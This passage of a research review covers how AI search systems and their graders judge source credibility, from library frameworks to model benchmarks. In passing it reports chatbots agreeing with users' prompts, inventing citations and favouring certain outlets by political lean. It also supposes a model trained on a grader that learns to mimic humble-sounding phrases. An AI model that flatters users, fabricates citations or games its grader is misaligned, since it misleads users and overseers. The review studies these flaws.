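The best-known reply is Baer's *It's all relative?* (2018). Baer concedes that the frame's opening sentences are easy to misread as meaning that expertise is a matter of opinion, but she points out that ACRL then asks learners to determine the validity of information and to examine all evidence critically. She argues that authority is "contextual, not arbitrary", and supports this with two ideas from outside librarianship. One is weak cultural relativism, which the political scientist Jack Donnelly developed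 in writing about human rights. On this view, culture is one source of moral rules among several, and some rights hold everywhere. The other is feminist standpoint theory, from which she takes the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's idea that the most objective truths are those that people confirm from different standpoints.

In *ACCentuating Epistemology in the ACC Frame* (2025), Campbell Rice and Helregel draw on research into how people's beliefs about knowledge develop. Absolutists think every question has one certain answer, while multiplists think knowledge is wholly subjective. Evaluativists accept that knowledge is uncertain but hold that evidence and argument can make one position better than another. The two librarians think the frame already guides students towards the evaluativist view, but they proposed adding a practice of making "careful judgments about knowledge claims", which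 suggests that the existing wording was insufficient.

Rinne's objection holds against the frame's definition of authority. ACRL described authority as "a type of influence recognized or exerted within a community", and a person can have that influence without ever being right, as the most admired writer on an anti-vaccine forum does. Goldman would call that writer a reputational expert. The frame accurately describes how people acquire reputations, but it misleads readers who treat it as advice on whom to believe.

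*Turning inward*, an essay favourable to the information-literacy framework, treats an author's identity as less important than whom the author is in conversation with and how the work circulates. A search system built on these priorities would reward falsehoods that circulate well.

Baer's reply succeeds against the broader charge, since a document with instructions to check validity and examine evidence doesn't present all sources as equal. Weak relativism supports her reply less than she suggests, because it concerns moral rules, and whether the siren sounded doesn't depend on anyone's culture. Standpoint theory supports it more, for the same reason that separate origins are valuable. If a resident, an official and an engineer all report that the siren failed, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of three officials, who might share a motive or rely on the same faulty log.

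Campbell Rice and Helregel also give an example of disciplines that recognise different authorities. Journalists may treat lived experience as a mark of authority, while scientists and engineers rarely do. This mostly reflects different questions rather than relativism, since a reporter wants to know what happened to particular people, while a chemist wants to know what happens in general.

The frame is harder to apply when two communities recognise different authorities on the same factual question, such as whether masks reduce infections. It offers only general advice to examine the evidence, although these are the cases in which an AI system that retrieves sources most needs a rule for choosing between authorities.

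### The 2026 revision

ACRL set up a task force in July 2024 to review the framework. Its members read more than 200 articles, ran a survey and held five focus groups. Librarians could comment on the first draft from 10 April to 8 May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Call for Feedback*). Payne (2026, *Pre-vote discussion*) invited ACRL's board to discuss the revised text online from 5 to 11 August, and Sharpe (2026, *Virtual Vote*) scheduled the vote for 12 to 18 August. One board member, Yasmeen Shorish, asked to discuss wording and copy edits before the board confirmed the result. The board approved the revision on 2 September, and Free (2026, *Revised Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education*) announced it on 6 October.

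ACRL kept the titles of the six frames, so it did not adopt Rinne's preferred wording. The word "truth" still doesn't appear in the authority frame, only under Information Has Value, where ACRL mentions "changing views of facts and truth" and people who present disinformation as truth. But in the authority frame, ACRL now tells learners to investigate whether sources are credible, because people may create or misrepresent research to mislead, which is closer to what the critics wanted.

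In the revised frame, ACRL describes publication type and author credentials as "surface-level indicators" that learners may rely on at first, which puts part of the CRAAP test at the beginner's stage. It also replaces "special experience" with "lived experience". In 2016 ACRL wrote that unlikely voices can be authoritative "depending on need". It now says that historically unrecognised and underrepresented voices can be authoritative, without that qualification.

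There is a sound argument for listening to such voices. If people have discounted a group's testimony for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, the group's reports are worth more than its reputation suggests, and a system that judges sources by reputation will miss good evidence. But some overlooked sources are unreliable, and the argument offers no way to tell which. A developer could use it as a reason to search beyond well-known outlets, but not to give extra credit to the sources found there.

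According to the authority frame, generative AI systems are not "inherently authoritative" and cannot critically evaluate information. The first point is right and fits the rest of the frame, in which nothing else has inherent authority either. The second is too sweeping. In the trial of Althea, the AI system from the previous section, people judged claims far more accurately while they could see its verdict and evidence. A system that can help people that much is doing something like evaluation, even if unreliably.

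Other passages are more useful to someone building or grading a search system. ACRL warns that chatbots tend to agree with the user's prompt, may invent citations, and can give uniform answers that don't reflect the breadth of the evidence. It also advises learners to value human-created sources over AI-generated ones when they want original thought and critical research. Filtering web pages this way would select them by how they were made, not by whether their statements are correct.

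Librarians still disagree about whether the framework is enough for teaching about AI. Some researchers want a separate framework because they think the existing one neglects technical matters such as opaque algorithms. Khailova, Wathen and Jones review the dispute in *Articulating generative AI information literacy competencies* and argue for extending the existing framework.

### Skills and habits of mind

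ACRL says it did not write the knowledge practices and dispositions as learning outcomes, and it leaves colleges to design measurable ones. Miller, Ross and Maye's *The Framework's Next Chapter* is an interview with Sara Miller and Leslie Ross, the two librarians who led the revision. Miller says threshold concepts are difficult to assess because they are "habits of mind which develop over time". Ross says a student can mimic a skill without understanding the idea behind it.

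Some parts can still be scored. In a companion document for nursing, ACRL (2026) describes competencies for each frame with the help of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning goals into levels such as remembering and understanding. A developer could similarly turn several knowledge practices into checks on a search trajectory:

| Knowledge practice | What a grader could check |
|---|---|
| Match the information need to suitable producers | Does each cited source have the type of authority the question calls for? |
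| Note whether information is stable or changing | If the fact can change, did the system look for a recent source? |
| Refine the search strategy | Did later queries pursue what earlier ones had missed? |
| Assess the gathered information for gaps | Does the answer tell the user what the search failed to find? |

The second check would have caught the outdated answer about PayPal's chief executive.

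Intellectual humility, openness to other views and awareness of one's own biases are much harder to score. If a grader rewards phrases that sound humble, a model trained on those scores will learn to produce them. Ross's warning about mimicry is therefore more serious for the dispositions than for the skills. A model may mimic an open mind just by adding a sentence about other perspectives, whereas mimicking a second search by running one still retrieves the pages.

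Graders can sometimes measure behaviour in place of a disposition. To test for openness, a grader could ask the system a question, hint at the wrong answer, and check whether it still finds and reports the evidence against the hint. This would measure the behaviour that matters to the user, though it wouldn't establish that the system has an open mind.

### Using them to grade an AI system

The CRAAP test has no rule for combining its answers. Malone's article was on topic, came from a doctor with relevant research experience and cited sources, so a grader awarding one point per heading might well give it four out of five, failing it only under "Purpose". Adding up points lets good presentation compensate for a serious fault. It would be safer to fail a page for one serious fault, such as misrepresenting the evidence.

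Currency is the part of the test most likely to catch a problem that lateral reading would miss, such as the age of PayPal's old article. How recent a page must be depends on the claim. A ten-year-old page can be a good source for a mathematical theorem but not for the name of a company's current chief executive.

The authority frame is better than the checklist for matching sources with claims, but graders would probably apply it less consistently. When Khailova and her colleagues sorted AI skills from fourteen publications under the six frames, they disagreed at first about where some skills belonged, partly because the frames overlap by design, and needed repeated discussions to agree. Even the simpler CRAAP test means different things to different teachers. *Is this professionally correct?*, a study of the criteria nurses use to evaluate information, notes that CRAAP evaluations tend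 to end in a verdict of good or bad, which the Toronto textbook tells students to avoid. A developer would have to specify whether a grader should give such a verdict.

Applying either standard to a few pages takes a machine little computation. Asking 25 questions about each of the seventy-odd candidate pages behind an answer in ChatGPT's slower setting would require more than 1,800 judgements, but a model can make most of those for a given page in a single reading. Time is a bigger problem for human teachers. In *Authority is constructed and contextual*, O'Neill describes how she and her colleagues struggled to fit the authority frame into single class sessions.

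The checklist's main weakness is that publishers can game it. On TeachLab, an education podcast, Joel Breakstone said that the CRAAP test directs students to parts of a website that people can easily manipulate to hide their real intentions. Publishers control the date, the author's biography, the reference list and the statement of purpose. Foreign propagandists with poor English used to find correct spelling harder to fake, but according to an opinion article in Education Week (2023), generative AI now lets them write flawless prose.

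## How language models rate and weigh sources by default

A developer who puts a source standard into a prompt adds it to what the model already learned about sources in training. That training affects both how the model rates an outlet when asked and which document it follows when two disagree, and the model doesn't always follow the document from the outlet it rates higher. Ratings are easier to study because researchers can compare them with those of professional raters, but a search assistant's answers depend on which document the model follows.

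### What the professional raters measure

NewsGuard, an American company, rates news sites on editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy. Its raters check, for example, whether a site has a corrections policy and names its owner. Media Bias/Fact Check rates sites as high, medium or low credibility based on factual accuracy, bias, traffic and longevity. Both mainly measure a site's track record and procedures, but Media Bias/Fact Check also gives some credit for size and age, which a new site cannot earn however good it is.

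Neither rating depends on the claim in question, so a developer who evaluates a model against either one is testing only whether the model can identify an outlet's general standing.

### Ratings on request

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* compared six models from 2024 and 2025 with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Each model received the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and had to call each site reliable or unreliable, without a definition of either word. NewsGuard considered 1,188 of the sites reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but agreed less often on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of the sites. The models' agreement with its high and low credibility ratings was often above 90%, but GPT-4o mini and Llama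 4 Maverick called about three quarters of its medium-credibility sites unreliable.

When a model has error rates like these, its approval of a site is stronger evidence than its rejection. Suppose it rejects 90% of unreliable sites and a third of reliable ones. It is then 6.7 times as likely to approve a reliable site as an unreliable one, but only 2.7 times as likely to reject an unreliable site as a reliable one. If 90 of 100 search results came from reliable sites, the model would reject 39 results, including 30 from reliable sites.

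The models wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others. When explaining their ratings, they often cited words such as "trump" and "deep state" for unreliable sites, and some cited "local news" for reliable ones. The study attributes the errors to training data in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together, so a model may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites.

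In a smaller test, 50 Italian volunteers and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure to judge Italian news sites. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Among the 27 sites both groups could judge, the agents rejected 77% of those the volunteers accepted. The agents consistently ranked ownership transparency among the three most important criteria, as a fact-checker might, while the volunteers often ranked it last. But the agents read only each outlet's homepage and up to two of its articles, so they could not verify a site's claims about its owner.

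The study's most quoted claim is that models imitate judgement by using associations they learned in training. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) wrote in an earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment*, that models rely on word associations and statistical priors "rather than contextual interpretation". In the journal version's abstract, they wrote only that models "may" do so. The best evidence for the claim is that the models rated sites nearly as well from the web address alone as they did with the homepage. On F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect rater, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with only the address and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79.

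These scores show that a model can rate most of the sites in the sample from memory. It may still use the page when given one, and Gemini's improvement suggests that the page helped. The words in the models' explanations are weaker evidence, since a model can produce a plausible justification that had little to do with its rating. Relying on memory isn't a fault in itself, because an editor who trusts Reuters without opening its website does the same.

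In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) tested how language models rate news sites when given only their web addresses. Their 2025 revision covers nine models and 7,523 sites, and compares the models' scores with a composite of six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Each model had to score a site from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it didn't know the site. Only 41% of the sites got a score from all nine models. Within each model family, larger models declined to give a score more often, mostly on less popular sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

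The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.50 with the experts' scores (a correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings). Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of each site in their training data, and that much of that data is the same. A developer who collects ratings from three models therefore gets far less information than three independent ratings would provide.

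Seven of the nine models also had a significant liberal bias, rating left-leaning sites higher relative to right-leaning ones than the experts did. Telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican usually shifted its ratings in favour of that party's preferred outlets. Telling it to answer as an Independent brought its ratings closer to the experts' than giving it no role. An assistant that adapts to its user's politics could therefore also change which newspapers it rates as credible.

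### When two documents disagree

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which document a model follows when two conflict. It used invented facts and sources so that the models could not answer from memory. The study covered 13 freely downloadable models from four families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. In a typical case, two tables give different nationalities for a fictional person, one from a government registry in a fictional town and the other from a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. The model must pick answer A or answer B. Each model saw all 7,440 conflicts in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

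The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's choice:

source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without sources

If a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 60% when A comes from the registry and B from the user, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Their combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either type of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

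This ranking is reasonable for the facts in the test, since a civil registry should have a reliable record of somebody's nationality. The test cannot show whether a model would reverse the ranking when an individual is the better authority, such as on whether a flood siren sounded on a particular street.

A model's stated preference between sources imperfectly predicted which one it favoured in practice. Schuster and colleagues made 195 comparisons between stated and actual preferences. In 139, the stated preference was for the same source but significantly stronger, and in 38, about a fifth, it significantly favoured the opposite source.

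When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" to questions about two conflicting tables with no stated source, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

Repeating a claim reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference | Source favoured |
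|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same user's table, printed twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models respond in almost the opposite way they should, since a second user may add evidence and a copy adds none. They usually favored an unsourced table that was repeated over a sourced table that appeared once. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model worked better.

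These models are older than the ones behind today's leading assistants, and they had to answer without reasoning first. A search system can also delete exact duplicates before the model reads anything. Reworded copies are much harder to detect, and the study doesn't establish how strongly they affect a model.

### Knowing a source's record and using it

Newer models vary widely in how they use information about a source. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 of them on invented disputes between two sources. The prompt stated how often trusted checks had confirmed each source's earlier reports. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them. In a separate request, they asked the model which source had the better record. They also varied whether the evidence for a claim had separate origins.

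| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of separate origins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could almost always identify the source with the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B never used this information in its choices. When two reports differ only in their sources' records, the odds rule always favours the better record, so GPT-6 Sol's 100 points is the right result. Its near-zero response to separate origins may be a weakness, or the records may already have determined its choice, because the test varied records and origins together. GPT-5.4, from the same company, behaved in almost the opposite way, so developers who upgrade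 to a newer model should test its handling of sources again.

Instructions can change how models weigh sources. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to a structured list of the same facts increased the effect of the records by 39 points in one Qwen model and 47 points in another.

Models do less well in tests with real outlets. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that one of 132 news outlets had given a particular figure, and asked the question again. A model that weighs sources well should move further towards the figure when it comes from a more reliable outlet. In matched comparisons, the more reliable outlet had the larger effect only 51% or 52%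 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at telling helpful figures from harmful ones but no better at distinguishing between outlets.

This experiment probably makes the models look worse than they are. The researchers produced each figure by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, and assigned outlets separately. Most of the figures were therefore wrong regardless of the outlet, and a model that already had the correct answer was right to ignore the outlet. When GPT-5 first answered correctly and was then given a wrong figure, it kept its answer 92% of the time. The result is more worrying for questions the model couldn't answer well, because it had little besides the source to judge the figure by.

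Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. These ratings correlated with expert ratings at 0.41, so the models had some information about the outlets' reliability. How much a model then changed its answer correlated at 0.46 with its own ratings but only 0.09 with the experts'. Asking for a rating first therefore helped, but the models still applied their own ratings inconsistently.

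Dates seem to affect models more dependably. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed more recent evidence more consistently than explicit reliability information. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, changing the time of the reported events moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 points. On topics where the facts don't change, a model that follows the more recent evidence would favour a careless new article over a careful old one.

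### Statistics that nobody could have obtained

The way a source presents its evidence can matter more to a language model than whether the evidence makes sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including three Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity. One source disagreed with the rest, sometimes giving only a number and sometimes adding a plausible method with either valid or impossible statistics. One impossible result put customer retention between 74.97% and 75.03% from a sample of 2,400, which would normally give a range about 3.5 points wide.

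When the models reviewed that result by itself, they identified the flaw in at least 95% of cases. They found some of the other flaws much less often. To measure a source's influence within the conversation, the researchers used this index:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenting source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the dissenter. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 when the statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. GPT-5.4 did a little better, averaging 0.58 and 0.48 respectively. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

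Some models noticed a problem with the statistics but relied on the source anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one range "suspicious" in its reasoning, then gave the source significant weight. Instructions to check the statistics made several models trust the impossible numbers less, but usually reduced their trust in valid numbers too. A search system may work better if the model checks each document separately and passes on the result before combining them, though Pradhan and Goley did not test this.

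### Outlets that a model has never seen

Agreement with expert ratings doesn't show that a model can judge an unfamiliar outlet, because for a familiar one it may only be remembering what others have written. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) offers some evidence on the difference between judging and remembering. It compares website rankings by five small and medium-sized open models with PageRank, a score that rises when other well-linked pages link to a site. PageRank therefore measures a kind of popularity, and the paper acknowledges that a respected specialist blog may score low.

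The best model, Qwen3-32B, reached a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank using only the sites' names. When it scored a list of sites together, adding text from their pages lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63. But the text helped it compare two sites with similar PageRank scores. It picked the higher-ranked site 37% of the time from the names alone, worse than guessing, and 73% of the time with the text. A site's pages therefore contain some information about its standing, at least when its name provides little.

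Popularity can still be a useful signal. Yao and colleagues collected ten pages for each of 120 yes-or-no questions on topics that attract misinformation, such as medicine. Qwen3-14B got 58% of the questions right when it used all ten pages, and 77% when it used only the page whose web address it had rated most authoritative. The researchers had deliberately mixed pages with high and low PageRank, so answers based on ordinary search results would probably improve less.

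A better test of judgement would use outlets that launched after the model's training cutoff. Researchers could collect 200 of them, have professionals rate them, and keep equal numbers of good and bad ones. If most were bad, a model that gives every unknown site a low rating, as Llama 3.3 did with gooddaytemple.com, would look accurate. With 200 outlets, agreement of 60% or more would be clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The model would rate each outlet under several conditions.

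| What the model receives | What agreement with the raters would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the outlet's name | The name gives clues, or the outlet was in the training data after all |
| Its articles, with all names removed | The model can recognise quality in the text |
| The same articles, rewritten in equally polished prose | This ability doesn't depend on style |
| The name and a search tool | The model can investigate an outlet as fact-checkers do |

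The researchers should check a sample of each outlet's factual claims in addition to using professional ratings, because even a dishonest new site can publish a corrections policy and name an owner.

Researchers would then need to test whether the model uses its judgement of sources when documents conflict. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a suitable design that separates a source's authority from how persuasively it is written. Researchers would vary the dates, the independence of the evidence and the instructions while keeping the possible answers the same. They would count how often the model changes its answer when it should and how often it does so in matched cases where it shouldn't. Without the second count, a model that follows whichever document came last could be mistaken for one that follows the better source.

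## Grading the sources that an AI answer cites

Outsiders can't easily see how a model weighs conflicting documents, but anyone can collect and grade the pages that an answer cites. The developer first has to decide whether to grade a domain (such as a newspaper's website), a single page, a claim paired with the page cited for it, or the whole answer. The outdated reply about PayPal's chief executive would pass if the developer graded only the domain, but fail if the developer graded the claim together with its cited page.

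### From rules to criteria

A rule becomes a criterion once it specifies what the grader looks at, what evidence counts and what earns each score. For example, to apply Wikipedia's rule that a source should have no stake in its subject, a developer could award 2 points if the publisher gains nothing when readers believe the claim, 1 if it has an indirect interest (such as a newspaper writing about one of its advertisers) and 0 if it gains directly. A manufacturer would get 0 for the claim that its pill works and 2 for the claim that it has recalled the pill. "Unknown" should be a separate mark, as in the procedure for checking publishers.

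Two people should grade the same sample separately before a model does the grading, because their disagreements show where the criteria are vague. While grading by hand, Jin and colleagues found that some of their criteria were ambiguous and rewrote them.

The table below covers the main rules of all three professions. The kappa values for support and for type of source come from Seo and colleagues, who compared a model judge with the majority verdict of three people on 200 examples per task. The errors given in points come from Jin and colleagues, whose judge scored pages from 1 to 5. The kappa for finding out who is behind a site comes from Wineburg and McGrew's human scorers. A dash means that none of these three studies measured agreement for that rule.

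| Rule | What is graded | Who or what can grade it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: the source directly supports the statement | Claim and page | Model judge | Kappa 0.86 |
| Wikipedia: the source has a reputation for fact-checking | Domain, for a topic and period | A rated list, or a model judge for unlisted sites | Average error 0.41 points |
| Wikipedia: the source has no stake in the subject | Claim and page | Model with a search tool | – |
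| Wikipedia: exceptional claims need several sources, and copies count once | Whole answer, claim by claim | Text-matching software, then a model that traces origins | – |
| Wikipedia: each view gets space in proportion to its prominence | Whole answer | Subject specialist | – |
| Fact-checkers: find out who is behind the site | Domain | Model with a search tool | Kappa 0.90 |
| Fact-checkers: look for better coverage | Whole answer, with its search trajectory | Model judge | – |
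| Librarians: the author is named and qualified | Page | Model judge, with a search for the author | Average error 0.44 points |
| Librarians: the information is current enough | Claim and page | Software for the date, a model for whether the fact changes | Average error 0.91 points (page alone) |
| Librarians: the source has the right kind of authority | Claim and page | Model for the type of source, specialists for the scores | Kappa 0.80 on the type |
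| Librarians: the answer admits what the search didn't find | Whole answer, with its search trajectory | Model judge | – |

Graders agree well on narrow questions, such as whether a page contains a statement. They may agree much less on whether to believe the statement, as was the case for the fact-checkers in Aslett's study. Most of the dashes are in rows where the grader has to compare several pages or know what a search missed.

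The amount of work also depends on what is graded. A developer can store a domain's grade and reuse it, but each new pairing of claim and page needs its own judgement. Checking whether pages copy one another means comparing them in pairs, which takes 28 comparisons for eight cited pages.

### Scoring pages one at a time

Jin and colleagues built their benchmark, SourceBench, by putting 100 questions to 12 systems. There were 20 questions each on shopping, multi-step facts, claims to verify, contested issues and everyday matters from the site Quora. The systems returned 3,996 sources, or about 330 each, and a model judge gave each source a total score out of 100 based on eight criteria. Relevance, accuracy and neutrality each count one and a half times as much as each of the other five, which are freshness, author, ownership, domain authority and layout.

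GPT-5 came first with 89, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83 and the AI search tool Gensee with 82. The other nine scored between 78 and 82, in this order: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the search tool Exa, Google Search, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Perplexity Sonar Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the search tool Tavily.

One of the authors, Yiying Zhang, is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose tool ranks third under the paper's weights. If all eight criteria count equally, Gensee falls to fifth, behind GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by less than a hundredth of a point on the five-point scale. The paper also concludes that good search can outperform advanced reasoning. Its evidence is that a DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 76.0 with Gensee, while the reasoning version scored 75.8 with Tavily. A gap of 0.2 points is too small to support that conclusion.

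Jin and colleagues write that their judge stays within 0.5 points of the human graders on every criterion, but their table shows larger average errors on three of the eight (0.54 for ownership, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness). The freshness error is larger than the gap between the best system on that criterion (Gemini 3 Pro, with 4.74) and the worst (Google Search, with 4.06). Averaging over 330 pages reduces random errors, but it wouldn't correct a consistent error, such as the judge regularly misreading undated pages.

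Some of the scoring rules are easy to apply but crude. Every page on a .gov or .edu address gets 5 for domain authority. The rule is hard to game because outsiders can't easily obtain such an address, but a student's homework on a university server gets the same 5 as a research institute's report. A page updated within the past year gets 5 for freshness even if it first appeared in 2012, so a publisher may be able to earn the score by changing a date.

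The total also has the weakness of adding up points on the CRAAP test, and the effect can be large. Suppose a page scores 1 for accuracy, the mark for demonstrably false or dangerous content, and 5 for everything else:

score = 100 × (1.5 × (5 + 1 + 5) + 5 × 5) / 47.5 = 87

This would put the page above the average of every system except GPT-5, so a developer who uses these criteria should require accuracy for a passing grade.

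The benchmark offers only a little evidence on whether better-scoring sources lead to better answers. GPT-5 had the highest source score and the most correct answers on the 20 multi-step questions (18%). GPT-4o got only 5% right, fewer than five systems with lower source scores. Across the nine systems compared, those whose pages scored higher for accuracy tended to answer more questions correctly, but those with higher author scores tended to answer fewer correctly. Twenty questions are too few to settle the matter, and the source scores are averages over all 100 questions, not just these 20.

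### Counting official and credible domains

Questions about public services are easier to grade because the responsible authority is usually known in advance. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,097 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of a language model from 576 public-sector web pages from Canada, the United States and Australia. The questions cover topics such as fees, deadlines and who qualifies for a benefit. Each has eight options, and a model must select every correct option and no others. Two specialists checked each question against its source page, and their verdicts matched in 96.8% of cases.

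To grade sources, the researchers calculate an authoritative hit rate:

hit rate for a question = official government addresses cited / all addresses cited

mean hit rate = sum of the hit rates / number of questions with at least one citation

Which sites count as official depends on the question. Only federal sites count for a federal question, while city, California state and federal sites all count for a question about San Francisco. Suppose a model cites two official pages for one question, one official page and three others for a second, and nothing for a third. Its hit rate, the share of cited pages that are official, is 1 for the first question and 0.25 for the second. The third question is left out of the mean, which is 0.63.

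The ten models had mean hit rates between 0.63 and 0.71, and the three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.2 Chat) ranked highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but was in the lower group for hit rate, and GPT-5.4 mini was in the upper group but ranked seventh for accuracy. The hit rate depends on who published a page, so an official page counts in full even if it is out of date or about something else. Answers without citations are left out. Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5% of the questions, so its hit rate covers a small part of its answers.

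Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. On the 150 questions that five volunteers each answered, the volunteers averaged 92.7% and Gemini got 77.3%. Part of this gap may be because the volunteers had unlimited time and searches, while the models had three rounds of searching and at most ten pages. The other models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3.6-Plus. On average, models got 65.6% of federal questions right and 56.7% of local ones.

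The researchers then looked for the cause of each wrong answer by asking the question again with search turned off and the correct page in the prompt. If the model still failed, they attributed the error to comprehension. If it succeeded, they checked the record of its first attempt. Averaged across the models, 34.5% of the errors came from answering without a search, and 37.6% from searches that missed the page. Liu and colleagues attribute both kinds, 72.1% of errors in total, to retrieval. In most of the remaining cases, the model had found the right page and still answered incorrectly. Comprehension accounted for less than 5% of any model's errors.

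The share for missed pages may be too high, because the method counts only the page that a question came from. If a model found the same rule on another government page and misread it, the error is classed as a retrieval failure. The 34.5% is more important for anyone grading sources, because those answers came from memory and the model had retrieved no pages to grade.

Vykopal and colleagues also graded domains, but they used 100 claims from fact-checkers' archives on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local affairs. In the second half of 2025 they put each claim to four assistants through the websites that ordinary users see. They worded it six ways, three for a user who wants to check the claim and three for one who already believes it. Their main measure is a credibility rate:

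credibility rate = citations of credible domains / citations of rated domains

Most ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the researchers added categories such as government sites and research publications, which they counted as credible.

| Measure | Perplexity Sonar | Qwen3 235B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sources | 86.3% | 80.0% | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| Non-credible sources | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
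| Statements that the cited pages support | 86.0% | 74.1% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| Sources per answer | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Answers that cite a disinformation site | 3.5% | 4% | 14% | 15% |

An average over all citations doesn't show how many answers cite a non-credible source, or how heavily those answers rely on it. Only 2% of GPT-5's rated citations went to non-credible domains, but with about 20 sources per answer, 15% of its answers included a disinformation site. Qwen3 235B rarely cited such sites, but when it did cite a non-credible source, about 60% of the facts in that answer rested on such sources.

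The four assistants cited disinformation most often on the war in Ukraine, 129 times in total, and roughly three quarters of those citations were linked to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's apparent beliefs had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's share of non-credible citations rose from 1.8% when the user seemed to be checking a claim to 2.7% when the user seemed to believe it.

The credibility rate leaves out unrated domains, so an answer that cites one respected newspaper and nine unrated blogs scores 100%. This avoids treating unrated domains as unreliable, but a developer should also report the unrated share. The groundedness figures may also be too high, because the researchers checked uncited passages against every source in the answer.

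### Matching the page to the question

Seo and colleagues object that rubrics such as SourceBench and the CRAAP test treat quality as a fixed property of a page, when the same page can suit one question and not another. This is mostly true of SourceBench, where relevance is the main criterion that depends on the question. The other criteria can still be useful. A page's owner, for example, doesn't change with the question, although how much the owner matters depends on the claim.

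The researchers' alternative scores each citation from 1 to 5 on three measures, and a citation fails on any measure where it scores 2 or below. Alignment compares the purpose of the page with what the user wants, so an advertisement fails when the user wants a fact. Suitability combines the subject with the type of publication. Fidelity measures whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. The researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models between 26 March and 9 April 2026, and could evaluate 761,495 citations. Of these, 5.1% failed on alignment, 27.1% on suitability and 30.6% on fidelity.

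The suitability score only partly answers the researchers' own objection. The judge takes the subject from the cited page and isn't given the question at this step, so a page gets the same suitability score in every answer. Question-and-answer forums get 5 on programming and 1 on medicine, which is sensible as a default. But a company's page on a medical subject gets 2 and fails, even when it is cited to show that the company has recalled its own drug. The specialists who checked the table, ten for each subject, agreed closely with one another, but they rated types of publication without a particular claim to consider.

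The study's main finding is a trade-off between suitability and fidelity. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations failed on suitability, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. The study also tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, Perplexity Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro, and none of the ten models did well on both measures.

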